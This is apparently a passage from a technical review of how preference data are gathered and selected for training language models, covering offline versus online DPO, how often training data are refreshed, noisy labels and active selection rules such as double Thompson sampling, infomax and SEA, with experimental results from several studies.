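The reward model's probabilities alone closed about half of the gap between offline and iterative DPO. Fresh data contributed at most the other half in this comparison, because the iterative version also drew each pair from a larger pool of samples and used the best and worst, which made the contrast clearer.

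This seems to conflict with Tang and colleagues' finding that better classification was not associated with better writing. But Tang and colleagues compared how well different policies classified pairs, while Zhang and colleagues changed what the policy was trained to predict. Softer targets can also improve a policy by keeping it from becoming overconfident about noisy labels, regardless of how they affect its accuracy.

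The quality of the winning responses is another candidate. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss when winners come from a distribution π_w and losers, independently, from a distribution π_l. It is proportional to

π_ref(y | x) × (π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x))^(1/β)

If β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, π_l cancels π_ref and the result is exactly π_w, so training can do no better than match the preferred responses. In the experiments, better preferred responses consistently improved the trained model, but the quality of the rejected responses made little difference. Raising the quality of the preferred responses still helped when the quality gap between the two was held constant.

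Online training produces better winning responses as the policy improves, so part of its advantage may come from those better winners. Pan and colleagues prove that online DPO reduces to supervised fine-tuning on the winners in a simplified case, where the winners are a fixed set of good responses and only the losers come from the current policy. Ordinary online DPO draws both from the current policy, so the proof doesn't show that its benefit comes only from imitating the winners.

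The same formula suggests why Tang and colleagues' high-quality pairs failed. If both responses come from the same strong policy, whatever they have in common appears equally in π_w and π_l and cancels out. Training then applies only the difference between that policy's better and worse responses to a reference policy that is still weak. High-quality winning responses therefore help only if the losing responses lack the same qualities.

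### The size of the gain and the frequency of refreshes

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest comparison of training on more and less up-to-date responses. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with DPO and varied how often the model that wrote the responses received the latest weights. This ranged from never in the offline version, where all responses came from the starting model, to after every update in the fully online version. The same reward model scored the responses in every version, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt formed the pair.

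For general instructions, they used 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT and trained for 1,500 updates. They measured the results on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark with harder prompts, using two versions of GPT-4 as judges:

| Benchmark and judge | Starting model | Offline | Refresh every 10 updates | Refresh every 5 updates | Refresh every update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
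| AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4-1106 | 27.3 | 53.2 | 81.6 | 78.7 | 83.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | 32.0 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 58.5 | 62.8 |
| Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | 21.3 | 38.3 | 59.4 | 60.7 | 60.1 |
| Arena-Hard, GPT-4o | 27.8 | 38.2 | 43.0 | 49.8 | 50.4 |

On three of the four measures, refreshing every 10 updates captured 93% to 97% of the difference between offline and fully online training. On the fourth, Arena-Hard judged by GPT-4o, it captured only 39%, while refreshing every 5 updates captured 95%. Refreshing every 100 updates made training too unstable to use with these settings.

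In mathematics, training on responses up to 100 updates old worked about as well as training on fresh ones. A program checked each answer, and every pair consisted of a correct and an incorrect solution. On the Math500 test, the starting model solved 47.4% of problems, and the model trained with offline DPO solved 53.7%. Refreshing the responses every 100 updates gave 58.9%, every 10 updates 57.2% and every update 58.7%. The standard errors are between one and two points, so these three results are practically the same.

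DPO seems to depend much less on fresh samples than PPO. In the PPO runs of Tajwar and colleagues, samples only three updates old slowed learning. One likely reason for the difference is that PPO uses the current policy's own samples to estimate how to improve it, while the DPO loss is valid for pairs from any source.

The gains are easiest to compare across experiments as multiples of offline training's improvement over the same starting model. Fully online DPO improved on the starting model by 1.8 times as much as offline DPO on Math500, and by 2.2 to 2.3 times as much on three of the four instruction measures. On AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4o as the judge, the multiple was 4.2, mainly because offline training improved so little on that measure. Three rounds of iterative training produced a multiple of 1.7 on AlpacaEval 2 in Dong and colleagues' experiment, and 1.4 on the simulated rater's reward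 in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. A developer who moves from offline to refreshed data can reasonably hope for 1.5 to 2 times the improvement, though the multiples from iterative training include the effects of other changes.

Three rounds may be too few to capture most of the benefit of refreshing. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the reward gain over the starting model was 0.16 after the first round, 1.20 after the second and 1.71 after the third, so it was still rising when training ended. Each round also added another third of the prompts, so the rise doesn't come from refreshing alone. A run of 1,500 updates that refreshes every 10 updates has 150 refreshes. There is little evidence on how the benefit grows between 3 and 150, and the best number probably depends on how far the policy moves between refreshes.

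The largest gains warrant caution for two reasons. In some runs, Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference policy along with the model that generates the responses, which weakens the KL penalty. Some of the improvement in instruction following may also reflect AI judges' preferences. After online training on the ChatGPT prompts, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 62.8 on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4o as the judge, compared with 43.5 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but the smaller model's Math500 score fell from 47.4% to 35.0%.

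These comparisons measure the quality of the final model, not label efficiency. Asghari and colleagues and Liu and colleagues ran experiments relevant to label efficiency. The former tested offline, periodic and online versions, and the latter also included an offline version.

### When fresh data do harm

Iterative training depends on the reward model, and a bad one can make it worse than no training at all. Zhang and colleagues flipped a share of the labels before training and repeated their comparison:

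| Average win rate | No labels flipped | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 41.2% | 40.9% | 19.3% |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 61.8% | 44.2% | 12.8% |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

With 45% of the labels flipped, the iterative model ended with a reward 1.5 below the starting model's, while offline DPO stayed slightly above it. The reward model had learned from nearly random labels, so choosing the responses it scored highest and lowest selected for its mistakes. More rounds of new responses couldn't correct this because the reward model never received new labels.

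A 45% flip rate is unrealistic, because two raters who each flipped that many labels independently would agree on only 50.5% of clear-cut pairs. At 30% they would agree on 58%, close to the lower end of the agreement Melo and colleagues report for real labellers. With 30% of labels flipped, iterative DPO still beat offline DPO, but offline DPO trained on the reward model's probabilities beat both, at 59.6%. When labels are noisy and the reward model is fixed, a developer may therefore gain more from training on probabilities than from generating new responses.

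Online training can also reduce the variety of its own data. On mathematics problems, Lanchantin and colleagues found that the entropy of the model's next-word predictions fell substantially in every version with refreshed responses. Adding a term to the objective to keep entropy up did not reliably prevent this. The decline was smaller on general instructions. As responses become more alike, random pairs provide less information, and a rule that selects from a pool has less variety to choose from.

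Training on fresh responses also takes longer. In Guo and colleagues' summarisation experiment, online DPO overtook offline DPO only after about 4,000 updates, shortly after the offline model had begun to overfit and lose quality. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) reports that online DPO, IPO and SLiC need significantly longer training than the method it proposes.

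### Developers who collect preferences in rounds

Some developers trained iteratively before controlled comparisons of DPO existed. According to Dong and colleagues, Anthropic, for an early version of Claude, and Meta, for Llama 2, collected new preferences on the responses of intermediate models and trained again. Both found that repeated rounds improved their models significantly. Both also varied how they generated the responses. Anthropic compared outputs from models at different stages of training, and Meta changed the sampling temperature, which controls how random the outputs are.

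The policy in the Claude project also moved far from its starting point. Dong and colleagues cite an average ratio of more than e^25 (about 72 billion) between the trained policy's probability of giving a response and the starting model's. For a response of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), that is an increase of only about 13% per token. Few samples from the starting model would resemble what such a policy writes, so labels on old responses would be of limited use for correcting it.

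Comparing successive versions of a commercial model can't show how much fresh responses contributed. A later version has usually learned from more labels in total, through a newer reward model, and the developer may also have changed the prompts, the instructions to raters or the training settings. To isolate the effect, a developer would have to collect equal numbers of new labels on responses from the original model and from the latest one, then train a policy on each set in the same way.

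## Choosing comparisons to train a reward model while the language model stays fixed

Experiments can rule out the effect of a changing policy by keeping the language model fixed. Every method draws its responses from the same language model, and only the reward model changes. If one method produces a better reward model from the same number of labels, the comparisons it chose are probably the reason.

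Dwaracherla and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind. In each round, they drew 32 prompts from a public set of requests for help. Gemini Nano, a small Google model, wrote 100 candidate responses to each prompt, and a selection rule chose two of them for labelling. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro and trained on human comparisons simulated the human rater. It agreed with the human label on about 75% of held-out comparisons. Its labels were sampled at random, and two labels for the same pair matched about 62% of the time on average, near the lower end of the range for human labellers.

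The reward model trained on these labels was a small network on top of Gemini Nano's last layer, and Gemini Nano's weights stayed frozen. After each round, the reward model trained on pairs drawn from the 3,200 most recent.

The researchers tested the reward model on 2,048 new prompts, selecting the response with the highest predicted reward from 100 fresh responses to each. The simulator then gave the probability that a rater would prefer this response to an ordinary one from Gemini Nano, and the win rate was the average of these probabilities. Selecting the best of 100 stands in for training the policy, because it shifts the output towards high predicted reward without changing any weights. The results are averages over five runs.

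### Four ways to pick two responses

The experiment compared passive exploration, which labels two different random samples, with three active rules:

- Boltzmann exploration uses a single reward model. It gives each candidate a weight of e^(r/τ), where r is the predicted reward and τ is the temperature, and draws two different candidates with probabilities proportional to these weights.
- Infomax uses an ensemble. For every pair of candidates, it computes the probability that one beats the other under each of the sampled reward functions, and it picks the pair for which this probability varies most.
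- Double Thompson sampling, which *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) also tests, draws one member of the ensemble at random and takes the candidate that this member scores highest. It then keeps drawing members until one favours a different candidate. After 30 failed attempts, it picks the other candidate at random.

The ensemble had ten small output networks, or heads, each with two layers of 128 units. A penalty kept each head close to its own random starting weights, so the heads could still differ where labels were scarce. Larger ensembles performed only marginally better.

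An ensemble is a simple example of an epistemic neural network, a network whose output depends on the input and on a random index z. Each value of z gives one plausible reward function, and the spread across values estimates what the network has yet to learn. In an ensemble, z is the number of the head. *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Asghari and colleagues, 2023) uses a version that needs less compute, called an epinet. This is a small extra network that takes the main model's features and z as input and adjusts the main model's output.

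### How the rules treat the same four responses

Suppose three heads give these invented rewards to four responses:

| Response | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.17 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.00 |
| C | −4 | 0 | −4 | −2.67 |
| D | 0 | −4 | 0 | −1.33 |

All three heads rank A and B above C and D, but their predictions differ sharply on whether C beats D. The probability that it does is 2% under head 1, 98% under head 2 and 2% under head 3, a variance of 0.31. The probability that A beats B is 27%, 73% and 62%, a variance of only 0.06, and every other pair has a variance below 0.03. Infomax therefore selects C and D for the rater to compare.

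Double Thompson sampling picks A and B because head 1 scores B highest and the other two heads score A highest. A label on this pair could directly change which response the system gives, while a label on C and D could help indirectly if the heads learned something from it that also applies to better responses.

At a low temperature, Boltzmann exploration would also pick A and B, since they have the highest average rewards. The two rules choose differently if we add a fifth response, E, with rewards of −1, −1 and 4. Its average is only 0.67, so Boltzmann exploration almost never selects it or tests whether head 3 was right. Double Thompson sampling includes E in two thirds of its pairs, because each head now gives its highest reward to a different response.

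### A tenth of the labels

Double Thompson sampling did best in Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiment. With about 3,000 labels, it matched the win rate that passive exploration reached with 30,000. Infomax did very well in the early rounds but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. The researchers suggest that infomax kept collecting information whether or not it helped to find good responses, as it does with C and D above.

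This conflicts with the prediction that infomax should suit a learner judged only on its final choice. But such a learner needs only information that could change that choice, whereas infomax selects for information about any comparison. Double Thompson sampling may therefore be closer to what bandit theory recommends.

Boltzmann exploration worked best at low temperatures, where it mostly compares the responses with the highest predicted rewards. At high temperatures it did about as well as passive exploration, as expected. No other rule the researchers tried with a single reward model beat Boltzmann exploration, but double Thompson sampling reached the same win rates with far fewer labels.

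In one example, the simulator preferred one response to a prompt over another 57.5% of the time, but both methods at some point predicted the wrong winner. With double Thompson sampling, the ensemble's uncertainty range still included the correct answer, and the prediction was later corrected. With Boltzmann exploration, the prediction was still wrong after 40,000 labels. This is only one hand-picked prompt, but it illustrates how a method that ignores uncertainty can get stuck on a mistake.

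The tenfold saving in labels depends partly on where along the learning curves the researchers measured it. All the curves flattened, and on a flat curve a small difference in win rate corresponds to a large difference in the number of labels. Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute the flattening to the reward models' limited capacity. Training only on the latest 3,200 pairs, which meant dropping older labels, may also have contributed.

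Active selection reduces the number of labels needed but requires more computation. Collecting 30,000 passive labels takes a little over 60,000 responses, while collecting 3,000 active labels from pools of 100 responses takes 300,000. The extra computation is worthwhile if people provide the labels, but less clearly so if a cheap AI judge does.

### Checking the uncertainty estimates

Infomax and double Thompson sampling are only as good as the ensemble's estimate of its epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that more data could reduce. The usual measure of prediction quality, marginal log loss, can't check this estimate. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the actual label, computed one label at a time.

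Suppose one model gives the first response in a pair a 50% chance of winning, while an ensemble has two heads that give it 90% and 10%. The ensemble's average is also 50%, so the two have the same marginal log loss. Their predictions differ when several raters label the same pair. If three raters all choose the first response, the single model gave that outcome a probability of 12.5%, and the ensemble gave it 36.5%, the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³. If the third rater disagrees with the first two, the single model's probability is still 12.5%, but the ensemble's is only 4.5%. Joint log loss scores several labels together, so disagreement between the heads lowers it when the raters agree and raises it when they are split.

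Two comparisons drawn at random are usually almost unrelated, so a joint test would need a very large number of them to reveal anything. Dyadic joint log loss avoids this problem by using a list that repeats two sampled comparisons several times. On this measure, Dwaracherla and colleagues' ensemble did much better than the single reward model, although their marginal losses were similar. The ensemble's disagreement therefore contained information about what it had yet to learn. The researchers also used the dyadic loss to choose learning rates, so it was not a fully independent check.

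Later comparisons have found no single best method for estimating uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares ensembles of small heads, ensembles that adapt all the model's layers, random dropout of units, and a Bayesian linear head, which keeps a probability distribution over the weights of the final layer. Methods scored higher for confident correct predictions and lower for confident wrong ones. Their ranking depended on the dataset and the model's size and earlier training. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) reports that existing uncertainty methods generally beat a baseline without uncertainty estimates, but not consistently across datasets and metrics.

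In *RewardUQ*, the small heads and the Bayesian head, which rely on frozen features, did much better on a model already trained to judge responses than on a general one. Dwaracherla and colleagues used a general model, so better features might have helped their heads too. However, *RewardUQ* measures only the quality of the estimates, not whether better estimates lead to better choices of which comparisons to label.

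*RewardUQ* also describes a problem with measuring uncertainty by the spread of raw rewards across heads. The training loss depends only on differences between rewards, so the rewards from different heads can drift apart even when the heads make the same prediction for every pair. Infomax avoids this by using win probabilities, and double Thompson sampling avoids it by comparing only responses to the same prompt under the same head.

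### Choosing among existing human comparisons

An earlier experiment had found no benefit from ensembles. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, used 92,858 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They hid the labels, then repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and used a rule to choose which one to reveal the label for. The rules included a form of Thompson sampling, picking the comparison on which the ensemble disagreed most, and picking the one where the model was least sure of the winner. Their reward models had 417 million parameters, and they fine-tuned every layer of each ensemble member. After 4,096 labels, none of the rules did significantly better than random choice.

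To find out why, Gleave and Irving used labels from a simulated rater whose true probabilities they knew, and measured how well disagreement within the ensemble predicted its error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and rose to only 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error. They suspected that the members were too similar because all started from the same pretrained model.

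Their Thompson sampling rule may also have favored some prompts for reasons unrelated to the quality of their responses. It chose the comparison with the highest predicted reward under a randomly chosen ensemble member, which required comparing rewards across prompts, and Bradley-Terry labels don't determine how those rewards compare. Double Thompson sampling doesn't have this problem.

Melo and colleagues returned to the same human data with a different method. They froze a 7-billion-parameter language model and trained an ensemble of small networks on its features. Choosing the comparisons with the highest epistemic uncertainty still did no better than random choice on the Reddit posts, partly because the data were redundant. The pool contained only about 14,000 distinct prompts, each appearing in six or seven comparisons on average. The researchers chose comparisons in large batches without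 updating the uncertainty estimates within a batch, and only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct.

Their method, BAL-PM, adds a second term to the score:

score = epistemic uncertainty + β × novelty of the prompt

Here β is the weight on novelty, not on the KL penalty. A prompt counts as novel if it lies in a sparse region of the language model's feature space and BAL-PM has chosen few prompts near it. BAL-PM updates the novelty term after each choice, so picking one prompt lowers the novelty of similar ones for the rest of the batch.

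BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random choice to predict preferences equally well on Reddit posts, and 68% fewer on news articles, which were not in the training data. The saving on Reddit posts stayed at 31% to 33% with models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, while choosing by uncertainty alone still gave no benefit. The researchers tested the score without each of its terms and found that both contributed.

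These gains are smaller than the tenfold saving with Gemini Nano, but the comparison with random choice is cleaner because both methods chose from the same pool and people provided the labels. The experiment measured how well the reward model predicted human choices, not whether it could improve a policy.

### Choosing pairs that cover new ground

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, measure uncertainty without an ensemble. Their method describes each response by a list of features φ, taken from a language model, and describes a pair by the difference z = φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′). The uncertainty of a pair is

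sqrt(zᵀ V⁻¹ z), where V = λI + the sum of zzᵀ over the pairs labelled so far

I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive constant. Suppose λ is 1 and each of the 99 pairs labelled so far differs only in length, by one unit. Another such pair has an uncertainty of 1/√100, or 0.1. A pair that differs only in tone, by one unit, has an uncertainty of 1, so the method picks it first.

In the version that Das and colleagues used in their experiments, V contains the features of the labelled pairs but not the labels, so the method could choose every pair before anyone had labelled one. This makes it a way to plan broad coverage rather than active exploration in the strict sense. The version in their proofs uses earlier labels to predict the outcome of each pair, and gives more weight to pairs with a close predicted outcome.

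*Reviving The Classics* (2025) uses D-optimal design, a related method from statistics that picks the set of comparisons that leaves the smallest overall uncertainty about the weights of the reward model's last layer. A comparison contributes most if the two responses have very different features but similar predicted rewards. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) notes that several recent papers have adapted D-optimal design for collecting preferences.

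Das and colleagues also prove that choosing prompts at random can fail. In their example, all prompts but one provide the same information, and the remaining prompt requires different information. With 10,000 prompts and 1,000 labels, there is at least an 80% chance that the learner never samples the unusual prompt and gets it wrong, losing a reward of about 9.2. This is the loss on the worst prompt, which is the measure used in the proof. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, the loss is less than 0.001. The result is therefore relevant to rare, high-stakes requests but provides little evidence about an average win rate.

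Das and colleagues ran an experiment with film reviews in which a sentiment classifier acted as the rater and always preferred the more positive text. A reward model trained on 5% of the 5,000 available pairs, chosen actively, was more accurate than one trained on 40%, chosen at random. They then used PPO to train GPT-2 with each kind of reward model. The policy whose reward model used 10% of the pairs, chosen actively, won 60% of comparisons against the policy whose reward model used 40%, chosen at random.

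They found the same 60% win rate on dialogue with a 2-billion-parameter model when both methods used 2,000 labels. But they had built the training set to show the value of careful selection. Pairs with nearly equal rewards made up 56% of it, compared with about 43% of the data it came from. The result shows that selection can help when a pool contains many uninformative pairs, but it probably overstates the gain on ordinary data.

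Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, choose prompts for which optimistic and pessimistic estimates of the best achievable result are far apart. They then compare the response with the highest optimistic estimate with a random one. In simulations with simple artificial prompts and up to 500 labels, this method beat a version that chose responses the same way but picked prompts at random, so the choice of prompts helped on its own.

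Mehta and colleagues trained the policy with DPO in their language-model experiments, so the results don't isolate the effect on a reward model. Active selection did better than uniform selection across models of up to 8 billion parameters, especially later in training. Mehta and colleagues describe these results as somewhat noisy because they could do only a few runs. Das and colleagues object to using a random response in each pair, since a promising response will usually beat it and the label will add little information.

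### Why the results differ

The main experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | What the rule chooses from | Labels from | Result against random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | 16 existing comparisons at a time | People | No significant gain |
| Melo and colleagues, uncertainty only | The whole pool of existing comparisons | People | No gain on Reddit posts |
| Melo and colleagues, BAL-PM | The same pool | People | 33% fewer labels on Reddit posts, 68% fewer on news |
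| Das and colleagues, dialogue | 8,000 existing pairs | Simulator | 60% win rate with equal labels |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | 100 new responses to each prompt | Simulator | About 90% fewer labels |

The number of options is one likely reason. A pool of 100 responses contains 4,950 possible pairs for a single prompt, so a rule can form a comparison that random sampling would almost never produce. Gleave and Irving had their rules choose from only 16 ready-made pairs at each step, and warned that this could understate the benefit of active learning.

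Frozen features don't explain the difference by themselves. Melo and colleagues also used them, but choosing comparisons by uncertainty alone still failed on the Reddit posts, even with much larger models. Active selection can also succeed with fine-tuning. Osband and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to classify text, and matched the usual performance with half the labels by choosing examples with an epinet. Unlike Gleave and Irving, they found that ensembles and dropout also helped. Their labels were categories rather than preferences, so they were probably less noisy.

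Redundancy explains Melo and colleagues' result well, because there was no gain without the novelty term and a clear gain with it. It can't affect Dwaracherla and colleagues' rules in the same way, because those rules never choose the prompts. It is a weaker explanation for Gleave and Irving's result, because 16 random comparisons from a pool with 14,000 prompts rarely repeat a prompt. Poor uncertainty estimates seem more important in their case. Their small model also left little room for improvement, because even when trained on all the labels, it agreed with the human raters only 62% of the time.

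Simulated raters may make selection look easier than it is. Dwaracherla and colleagues' simulator was about as inconsistent as human raters, but its label probabilities followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Its rewards also came from a language model in the same family as the one that supplied the reward model's features, and human preferences may fit those features less well.

### What a fixed policy leaves out

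In Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiment, the passive method labels two raw samples, while the active methods choose two from 100. Picking two of the 100 at random would be practically the same as passive exploration, so the larger pool helps only with a rule for choosing from it. A simple rule might capture much of the benefit. The experiment didn't test a rule that ignores the labels, such as picking the two most dissimilar responses, so it can't show how much of the gain required learning from earlier labels.

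A form of the on-policy effect also remains. In the final test, the reward model must pick the best of 100 responses. A random pair contains that response only 2% of the time, so passive exploration rarely trains the reward model on the kind of response it will have to score. Boltzmann exploration and double Thompson sampling train it on such responses all the time. Ordinary online training would partly correct this for passive exploration, because the responses in random pairs improve as the policy does.

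Boltzmann exploration at a low temperature is therefore a more useful baseline than passive exploration. It compares responses that the current reward model scores highly, much as online training does, but without using uncertainty estimates. Double Thompson sampling's large advantage over Boltzmann exploration is the best evidence in this experiment that uncertainty estimates help.

Dwaracherla and colleagues found that the advantage over passive exploration seemed to grow with the number of labels, and suggested it might reach several orders of magnitude with billions of interactions. A fixed policy favours this growth because random pairs remain as uninformative as they were at the start. When the policy learns, bandit theory predicts that the advantage should shrink as good responses become common. Liu and colleagues re-tested the fixed-policy design alongside methods that train the policy.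 Asghari and colleagues, including three of the four people who ran the Gemini Nano experiment, also began training the policy, and returned to infomax with pools of only 16 responses.

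## Uncertainty-guided selection while the language model is being trained

When the language model is also being trained, an active rule has to outperform random selection from pairs that improve with the policy. Two experiments include that baseline. Liu and colleagues trained small summarisation models and compared offline training, online training on random pairs and online training on actively selected pairs. Asghari and colleagues made the same comparison with a 9-billion-parameter model and added a version that trains in periodic rounds.

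### How SEA chooses pairs and learns from them

Liu and colleagues propose a method called SEA, for sample-efficient alignment. They started with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, an open family of research models. The models had already been fine-tuned to summarise Reddit posts. Each run had 50,000 prompts and allowed up to 50,000 labels, which came from an 8-billion-parameter reward model acting as the rater.

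SEA repeats four steps on batches of 128 prompts:

1. The current policy writes 20 candidate summaries of each post.
2. SEA draws one head at random from an ensemble of 20 and takes the candidate that this head scores highest.
3. For the second response, it takes the candidate whose chance of beating the first one varies most across the ensemble.
4. The rater labels the pair, the ensemble trains on batches drawn from all the labels so far, and the policy makes a DPO update.

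If the labels come from live users, SEA replaces step 3 with a second random draw from the ensemble, which makes it double Thompson sampling.

Liu and colleagues put the heads on a frozen transformer of 0.4 billion parameters, taken from an existing system for ranking responses. This choice may have helped, because small heads did better on such a model in *RewardUQ*.

SEA also trains the policy on synthetic labels. After the first 1,000 labels, only 70% of the pairs go to the rater, and a randomly drawn head labels the other 30%. The ensemble never trains on these synthetic labels. Liu and colleagues use them because a policy trained only on the rater's labels could stop proposing the responses on which the heads differ. Training it on labels from individual heads as well keeps such responses in the candidate pool.

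In all nine combinations of three model sizes and three loss functions (DPO, IPO and SLiC), online training on random pairs used labels more efficiently than offline training, and SEA did better than both. With DPO, SEA needed between a fifth and a half as many labels to reach the same win rates as online training on random pairs. Each result is an average of three runs.

The benefit of active exploration depended on the loss function. With the 1-billion-parameter model, offline training reached a win rate of about 70% against the starting model with each loss. Active exploration improved on that much more with DPO than with IPO or SLiC, so a developer who uses a loss other than DPO can't assume the same benefit.

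### Exploration, synthetic labels and best-of-N

SEA differs from ordinary online DPO in more than how it chooses pairs, so Liu and colleagues built seven versions of the 1-billion-parameter system to isolate the effect of each part. On test prompts, some versions use the policy's response directly, while others use best-of-N sampling, in which the policy generates several responses and the reward model selects one.

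| Version | Pairs for labelling | Synthetic labels | Policy | Answers at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random | No | Trained | Policy |
| 2 | Active | No | Trained | Policy |
| 3 (SEA) | Active | Yes | Trained | Policy |
| 4 | Random | No | Trained | Best-of-N |
| 5 | Active | No | Trained | Best-of-N |
| 6 | Active | Yes | Trained | Best-of-N |
| 7 | Active | No | Fixed | Best-of-N |

Version 3 did best, followed by version 2 and then version 1. With best-of-N sampling, version 6 did best, followed by version 5 and then version 4. Choosing pairs actively therefore helped without synthetic labels, and adding synthetic labels helped further. The comparison of versions 4 and 5 is especially useful because both train a reward model and use it at test time, so having a reward model can't explain the difference.

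Version 7 copies the design of Dwaracherla and colleagues and keeps the policy fixed. It stopped improving once its reward model converged, because a reward model can only select from the responses the policy generates.

The two-to-fivefold saving in labels comes from the full method, which also uses synthetic labels, so exploration accounts for only part of it. The method adds about 0.43 synthetic labels for each label from the rater, which gives the policy about 1.43 training pairs per real label. If a synthetic label were as useful as a real one, the synthetic labels alone would reduce the number of real labels needed by a factor of 1.43, and active selection would account for a further factor of about 1.4 to 3.5. Synthetic labels are probably less accurate than real ones, but they also improve the candidate pool, so active selection could account for more or less than this estimate.

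The size of the pool is harder to rule out as an explanation. The versions with random pairs label two samples from the policy, while the active versions choose two from 20. None of the seven versions uses the larger pool with a simpler rule, such as pairing the best and worst candidates according to a single reward model. Dong and colleagues used pairs of that kind in their iterative training. The ablation therefore shows that SEA's way of choosing from 20 candidates beats labelling two random samples, but some of the gain may not need an ensemble.

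SEA also saves labels but uses more computation. It generates 20 responses for every pair, including pairs with synthetic labels, while the passive version generates two. To reach the same win rate, SEA needs a half to a fifth of the labels but generates roughly three to seven times as many responses.

### The best rule for each aim

Bandit theory predicts that the best selection rule depends on whether the responses shown during training matter. Liu and colleagues tested this on the same 1-billion-parameter model by comparing double Thompson sampling with two other rules. SEA's rule for paid annotators pairs a promising response with the one that makes the outcome most uncertain. The third rule uses only uncertainty, choosing the pair whose difference in reward varies most across the ensemble.

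Double Thompson sampling produced the best responses during training, and the rule based only on uncertainty produced the worst. But when Liu and colleagues tested the trained policy on new prompts, SEA's rule for paid annotators did best, the uncertainty rule came second and double Thompson sampling came last.

In the invented example from the Gemini Nano discussion, infomax compares the two poor responses, C and D, and double Thompson sampling leaves out the uncertain response, E, a third of the time. SEA's rule always compares E with a good response, A or B, to test whether E is better.

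This agrees with the theory, but it seems to conflict with Dwaracherla and colleagues, who found that double Thompson sampling gave the best final results and that infomax fell far behind. One explanation is that labelled pairs in their experiment trained only the reward model, while in SEA they also train the policy through DPO. Liu and colleagues point out that double Thompson sampling tends to choose two responses of similarly high quality, which gives DPO a weaker learning signal and makes the updates smaller. A selection rule can therefore do well in the SEA experiments either because it finds informative comparisons or because it finds pairs with a clear contrast, and the results don't separate the two.

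The result is also weaker evidence about infomax than it might seem, because the uncertainty rule measured disagreement in reward differences rather than in win probabilities. If one head scores the first response 5 points above the second and another scores it 9 points above, the heads disagree a lot about the reward difference. But both give the first response more than a 99% chance of winning, so infomax would skip the pair because the learner would learn almost nothing from the label.

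### Two rival methods in the same system

Liu and colleagues also re-ran two earlier exploration methods, APL and XPO. APL chooses pairs for DPO using the reward implied by the policy's own probabilities, and XPO adds an exploration bonus to the DPO loss. The developers of these methods had tested them with only a few rounds of large batches, but Liu and colleagues ran them fully online, with the same starting models, rater and label budget as SEA.

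APL was much more label-efficient than random selection with the 1-billion-parameter model. The advantage shrank as the models grew, and at 6.9 billion parameters APL performed almost the same as random selection. XPO ended slightly above random selection at 1 billion parameters and below it at the two larger sizes.

The results also changed with the rater. When GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, supplied the labels instead of the reward model, the judgements were less consistent and the learning curves varied more. APL now learned quickly at first, but random selection later overtook it. XPO was unstable early on but finished above random selection. SEA still had the best label efficiency and final win rate.

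A method's advantage in one set-up is therefore weak evidence that it will help in another. SEA is the only one of the three methods to beat random selection at every model size and with both raters, but Liu and colleagues designed SEA and tuned part of it for this system. For APL and XPO they used the original papers' recommended settings, which may not suit training with hundreds of small updates. They also tried GPT-4o-mini as the rater only with the smallest model, where APL had looked strongest.

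XPO's weak results may be caused by the method itself. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li) shows that under KL regularization, existing bonuses can push the policy towards responses that the reference policy already finds likely. Such a bonus would discourage the discovery of unusual responses, which it is meant to encourage.

### One training step with Gemma 9B

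Asghari and colleagues used a 9-billion-parameter model from Gemma, Google's family of open models. According to a review of the paper in the newsletter The Weekly Salt, *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, the rater was a simulator based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human data. The experiment used about 200,000 prompts and measured the win rate against the supervised fine-tuned model.

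Asghari and colleagues compared offline training, periodic training, online training and online training with infomax. With infomax, the policy generates 16 responses to each of 64 prompts. Infomax then uses an ensemble of 100 members to choose one of the 120 possible pairs for each prompt, and the simulator labels that pair.

Each ensemble member combines two small networks on top of the language model: a prior network, which keeps its random starting weights throughout training, and a differential network, which learns from the labels. The differential networks learn to correct for the random priors where there are many labels, so the members' predictions converge there, but the priors still make the predictions differ where there are few.

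A separate head gives the best estimate of the reward. It trains with the layers below it, which makes this reward model more flexible than the frozen ones in the experiments with Gemini Nano and Pythia. The differential networks then train on the same labels while those shared layers stay frozen, so a hundred members take little more compute than one.

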